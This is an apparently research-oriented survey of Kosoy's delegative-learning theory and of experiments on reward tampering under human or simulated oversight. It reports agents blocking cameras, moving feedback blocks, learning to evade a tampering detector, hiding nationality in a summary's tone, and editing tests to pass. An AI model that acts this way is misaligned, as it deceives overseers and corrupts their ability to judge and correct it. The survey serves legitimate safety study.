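*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) applies this idea to planning in a Markov decision process whose reward function omits an unknown penalty. The planner knows only that the penalty lowers a reference policy's reward by at most η on average. It looks for the policy that does best under the worst penalty consistent with that bound. With η = 0.001, a policy that visits some state 50 times as often as the reference policy could lose 0.05 to the penalty, so it needs about that much more reward to be worth choosing.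 The post proves that the best such policy needs no memory of earlier states and gives an algorithm that finds one in a reasonable time.

This planner already knows how the environment works and never consults an advisor. Kosoy expected that a learning agent could converge to the best policy within a limit on divergence, but described this as a plan, not a result. The limit must also apply to whole courses of action. A policy that is at most 1 percent more likely than the advisor to make any given choice can still be about 21,000 times as likely to follow a particular path of 1,000 rounds, and a slow corruption would happen through many small steps.

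Requiring a policy to stay close to an imitation of a person can also keep an AI system from using its abilities. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. Its best imitation of a person usually fails to solve the puzzle, so a policy that has to stay close to the imitation usually fails too. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts and the permitted ratio is 100, the system solves at most one puzzle in 10,000, although it could solve them all without the constraint.

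### A different set of values in every state

Kosoy's other proposal from 2019 drops the label "corrupt". It gives each state its own reward function, which specifies how good every state is from the point of view of the person as they are in that state. The environment becomes a game in which a different player controls the action in each state, and the aim of learning is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

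Suppose a clear-headed owner values a working robot at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0. Once flattered, the same owner values flattery at 1 and work at 0.3, and so would keep the flattery going forever. The clear-headed owner foresees this and never lets it start. This is the only equilibrium, so a robot that starts with a clear-headed owner doesn't flatter.

The model does not require anyone to decide which of the two owners is corrupt. But if somebody else has already flattered the owner the robot starts with, the robot's equilibrium policy is to continue. The model also does not distinguish a person who has learned to like opera from one who has been drugged. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks there is a neutral way to tell them apart.

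In the simplest version of the proposal, each time the agent visits a state, it learns how that state's reward function rates all the states it has visited before. In a delegative version, the advisor would follow the reward function of whatever state they are in. Kosoy hoped to prove that the agent comes close to an equilibrium, but so far this is a sketch with no theorem. The result on catastrophes has a full proof, and the idea of staying close to the advisor has one only for planning.

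### The gadget and the diary

All of these models assume that the advisor's behavior gives some warning about corruption. Shah challenged this assumption with the example of a nanorobot whose danger the advisor doesn't see. Shah connected the example to a known problem with prohibitions called the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent that can't carry out one harmful plan looks for the most similar plan that nobody has ruled out.

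Kosoy's reply is that the advisor does nothing they don't understand. Taken literally, this would limit the agent to simple plans, so Kosoy imagines that the advisor keeps a diary of their thoughts and acts on a complicated plan only after writing down the reasons for it. An agent that may do only what the advisor might do must then also write down reasons that the advisor can understand and finds convincing.

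In a separate discussion, a commenter asked why anyone should expect good judgment from an advisor who works alongside an AI system. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. Someone who takes over a half-built machine from a robot may not know what the next part is for, as they would if they had built the first half themselves, even if the robot did exactly what they would have done. The theorems don't account for this difference. The diary is meant to reduce it by recording the reasons for the work so that the advisor can read them before taking over.

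The commenter's example was an AI system building a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand. The commenter argued that if the system first has to explain the reactor in the diary, this is just transparency under another name. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought it was an advantage that nobody has to add transparency by a separate technique. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation, so neither would the agent. Kosoy had not worked the diary into a formal model.

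The diary gives some protection against manipulation, since the agent can write only what the advisor could have written. Kosoy concedes that this is insufficient, because the agent can write every argument the advisor might have thought of for a plan and leave out every argument against it.

An invented example shows how the October rule allows such a page. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a plan and ten against, and the advisor would think of each independently with a probability of one half. The advisor then has about a one-in-a-million chance of writing all ten in favor and none against. Because that chance is more than zero, the rule lets the agent write this page every time. A limit on divergence would work better. If no page may be more than 1,000 times as likely from the agent as from the advisor, the agent can write the one-sided page at most about once in 1,000 times.

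Kosoy planned to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Shah thought this was a good direction.

### How much influence does an AI system have?

In the mathematics, a small error in every round counts as much as a large one that happens once. There is now some evidence from politics on how easily an AI system could produce either kind of error in a real advisor. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

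Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match a single conversation, and nothing in the result suggests that it would.

This is fairly reassuring about the robot's compliments, but much less so about the diary. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. An advisor who reads the agent's diary before approving a plan sits through one as part of the job, so the 21-point figure is more relevant.

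*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI systems with human experts, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could produce large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match a system that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length.

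That last result favors Kosoy's restriction to explanations the advisor could have produced, as long as the restriction covers how much the agent writes and how fast. But both experiments are about opinions and donations. An advisor who decides whether to switch on a reactor has more reason to be careful, but may be less able to check what they read.

### Is it more than a cheaper review?

Kosoy accepted Shah's comparison with human review, provided that the review is very conservative. The softer version would have no sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions. Kosoy describes its aim as an agent that does what the advisor would do on their "best day".

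Delegation also differs from ordinary review in how exposed the human is to manipulation. A reviewer looks at plans the agent has selected, and an agent that wants approval will select those that look best to the reviewer. An advisor sees no proposal and simply acts. Shah's advisor might well approve the nanorobot if the agent presented it as a better paperclip machine, but would be very unlikely to build one unprompted.

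The diary removes part of this advantage. The advisor must again judge the agent's written argument before starting a reactor, or anything else the advisor would never start without an explanation.

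## Experiments with human guidance when rewards can be tampered with

Kosoy's results are theorems, and nobody appears to have published an experiment with the October algorithm. The closest experiments use other forms of human help, such as choosing between two actions or scoring a single action. How much we can learn from them about delegation depends on whether the human stays reliable in a corrupt state, whether the agent has to notice a danger before it asks for help, and whether a single mistake is irreversible.

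### A programmed parent

In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained agents in five of the small worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent stops, proposes two actions and performs the one its "parent" prefers. If the parent rejects both, the agent proposes two more. In familiar surroundings, the agent acts alone but records short clips of its behavior, which the parent later compares in pairs. The agent trains its policy to predict these preferences. Like the agent in Kosoy's first post, it learns its task without a reward signal.

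The agent measures familiarity by counting how many times it has already asked with the same four cells around it. After f such questions, it asks again with probability p^f. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and an eighth of the time after three. With p = 0.99, it still asks 61 percent of the time after 49 questions.

In one world, an untrained agent has to cross an island without falling into the water, which ends the attempt. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, each lasting until the agent learned the best route.

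| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Clip comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Clip comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Both forms of help, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both forms of help, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent hardly ever drowned, but it asked about most of its steps, which is close to having a human review every step. The parent never approves a step into the water, so the remaining deaths must come from steps the agent took without asking. All the agents could start again after drowning, but in the environments Kosoy's theorems cover, death would be permanent, so an average of 0.6 deaths would be far too many.

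The clearest case of a false reward is the garden where a bucket makes every plant look watered. A milder case is a world where the penalty for a forbidden shortcut disappears when no supervisor is present. Frye and Feige trained the agent there with 50 questions while the supervisor was present. It never took the shortcut in 100 tests without the supervisor, although in four of them the changed surroundings made it walk into a wall.

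The garden took much more human input. The parent answered 1,000 questions about one-step clips, then 1,000 each about clips of two, three and four steps. The parent's own method, walking clockwise around the garden, waters about two plants in ten steps. Frye and Feige also trained an ordinary learner in a world without the bucket. It watered more than five plants, and the parented agent came close to that. As in Kosoy's combination-lock example, the helper only had to recognize a good result.

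Frye and Feige report how many plants the agent watered, but not how often it stepped into the bucket. They argue that it would not learn to step in, because the parent never prefers a clip that shows this. But their parent was a program that calculated every answer from the true reward, so its answers always reflected the real plants. Kosoy's locally sane advisor, by contrast, doesn't have to stay reliable when the agent is in the bucket. If a human judged clips from the agent's own camera, those recorded in the bucket would show a perfectly watered garden, and the human might well prefer them.

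The agent only has to recognize that its surroundings are new, not that they are dangerous, before it asks for guidance. This works less well if a dangerous place looks like a familiar one.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In these worlds, the agent's actions cannot change what its parent tells it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It uses a model called a corrupt feedback Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action and sends the supervisor a question in each round. The answer passes through a corruption function that depends on the state the agent's action just led to.

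*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by the same DeepMind team, uses this model. The supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent can just choose the action with the highest expected score. In one example, the agent in effect chooses between working, which the supervisor scores as 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor scores as 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives in that round.

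An agent that asks about the action it takes sees a score of 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. The decoupled agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes the first and asks about the second. If it presses the button half of the time, this adds an average of 5 to the score for either action, so questions about working receive an average of 1 + 5 = 6 and questions about the button receive 0 + 5 = 5. If it presses the button 90 percent of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. Working scores 1 higher in both cases, as it would without the button.

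The general argument is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about and c the amount that corruption adds to the score. A standard learning method, policy gradients, changes the policy in proportion to

(true score of k + c) × gradient of log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. Since c depends on the action taken and not on k, its average contribution is the average of c times the average gradient. The average gradient is always 0, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. Corruption therefore makes learning noisier but does not push it in any direction.

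Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score, needs a correction in addition to independent draws. While the policy favors the button, the agent presses it more and asks about it more, so questions about the button coincide with the bonus more often than questions about working do. The team corrects this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. They ran each method 100 times on the button example from random starting estimates. The corrected method favored working for more than 80 percent of the steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected one in 15, and ordinary learning from approval in none.

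All of this assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. A compliment fits this assumption if it puts the owner in a generous mood, but not if it convinces the owner that compliments are valuable, because that raises the score only for questions about compliments. The team concedes that the assumption is too strong for many real cases.

### Feedback stored in two blocks

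The team then tested the method in a simulated 3D room, where the agent collects small apples worth 1 and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The agent receives feedback encoded as the distance between two blocks in the same room. Pushing one block makes the next reading false, while pushing the other makes every later reading in that episode false.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
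|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is presumably the rate of accidental bumps. Most of the improvement comes from approval alone. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't go looking for the blocks, though it uses them if it passes by. Decoupling removes most of the remaining tampering. In a second task, where the supervisor's scores also discouraged tampering, decoupling made no clear difference. All the approval-based agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent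 of episodes, compared with 68 percent for ordinary learning.

Detecting tampering, the obvious alternative to delegation, was less reliable when the agent had trained against the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46 percent of episodes.

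In this experiment, the helper's answers become false in the corrupt state but still rank the actions correctly, which is again a stronger condition than Kosoy's. The agent never has to recognize danger, because it asks the helper in every round. Training takes about 100 million steps, and no human could answer that many questions. The helper was a neural network that had already learned the same task from secure rewards. Even the worst push affects only one episode, so no mistake is permanent.

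The team also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator, which bears more directly on delegation, where the agent learns from what the advisor does. With a secure channel, these agents did nearly as well as the best in the table. When the demonstrations came through the blocks, one method's return fell to roughly half and the other's to a quarter. A displaced block adds the same amount to every score, which preserves their ranking, but it turns the code for one demonstrated action into the code for another. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent sees the advisor's choice correctly, at least until it enters a corrupt state.

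### Approval before the outcome is known

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) returned to agents that learn from approval without planning ahead. In their test of sensor tampering, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for pushing in both. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while agents that considered only the next step, guided by an overseer's approval, pushed in one box as intended.

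The overseer has to judge each action before its results are known. In another task, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summaries. An advisor who picks actions in advance is safer in this respect than one who grades outcomes, because the outcomes may already be corrupt.

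In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reexamined the camera task. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, an ordinary agent tampered in 91.5 percent of cases, while an agent trained with approval from a perfect overseer never tampered and did the task correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best agent still didn't tamper, but it did the task correctly only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably not learned enough to tamper or to do the task.

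### Coding agents that can report a broken test

In these experiments, the training procedure decides when the agent gets help, but some recent trials with language models leave that decision to the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could instead end the attempt by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

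The most informative recent trial, Gomez's *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), used nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Most of the checkers reject correct solutions, for example by accepting only one of several valid answers. This reverses the shower example, because honest work can have a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0. An agent can still pass by copying expected answers into its program or editing the test file. Gomez counts both as hacking, even if the submitted program is correct.

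Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, which gives 360 attempts per condition. Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer, some had a written policy against hacking, and some had both. Another group had only a brief instruction not to hack.

| Condition | Attempts with hacking | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.6% | no tool |
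| Brief instruction | 16.9% | no tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | no tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models hacked, both of them Gemini models. The agents solved about half of the problems with or without the intervention, so they were not simply reporting faults instead of working. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, and agents that reported also hacked in only two cases.

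Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of the prompt, which told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. The combined condition also used slightly different wording from the others. Gomez had screened out six models that hacked in fewer than 8 percent of attempts, so the 23.6 percent figure overstates how often current models hack on these problems.

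The reviewer is outside the agent's workspace, and nothing in the experiment can corrupt them. Each attempt runs in its own isolated container, so editing a test file does no lasting damage. But the reviewer never replies, and the tool only returns a fixed receipt stating that no further attempts are necessary. Unlike Kosoy's agent, which asks to learn which action is right, these agents only get a legitimate way to stop.

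According to Gomez, the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued their intrusion for days after they had found the correct answer, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Gomez suggests that a human who read a report of this belief could have corrected it. That would require a way to reply to the agents.

### Noticing the problem first

An agent that decides for itself when to report has to notice that something is wrong. Gomez's agents often did, and raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 attempts, but their submitted answers mentioned a concern in only 213. For one problem, the fault affected only tests that the agents couldn't see, and they almost never detected it. The faulty shower would be even harder to detect, because a reading that is too high doesn't obstruct the agent and so gives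 it no reason to complain.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied when an agent should ask a supervisor for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. Asking consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Its internal state apparently did not represent the coin at all. Kosoy's agent can ask before its first mistake because it has hypotheses about what the advisor would avoid, but it couldn't have a hypothesis about a coin that it doesn't represent.

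In some newer theory, help may come only after the first sign of trouble. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that a certain agent will hand control to a mentor as soon as a catastrophic event with a simple description first occurs. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down. No computer could run this agent exactly, so it cannot yet be tested. Its designers also point out that the agent might already have built a successor without the same restriction, and the mentor may be unable to stop it.
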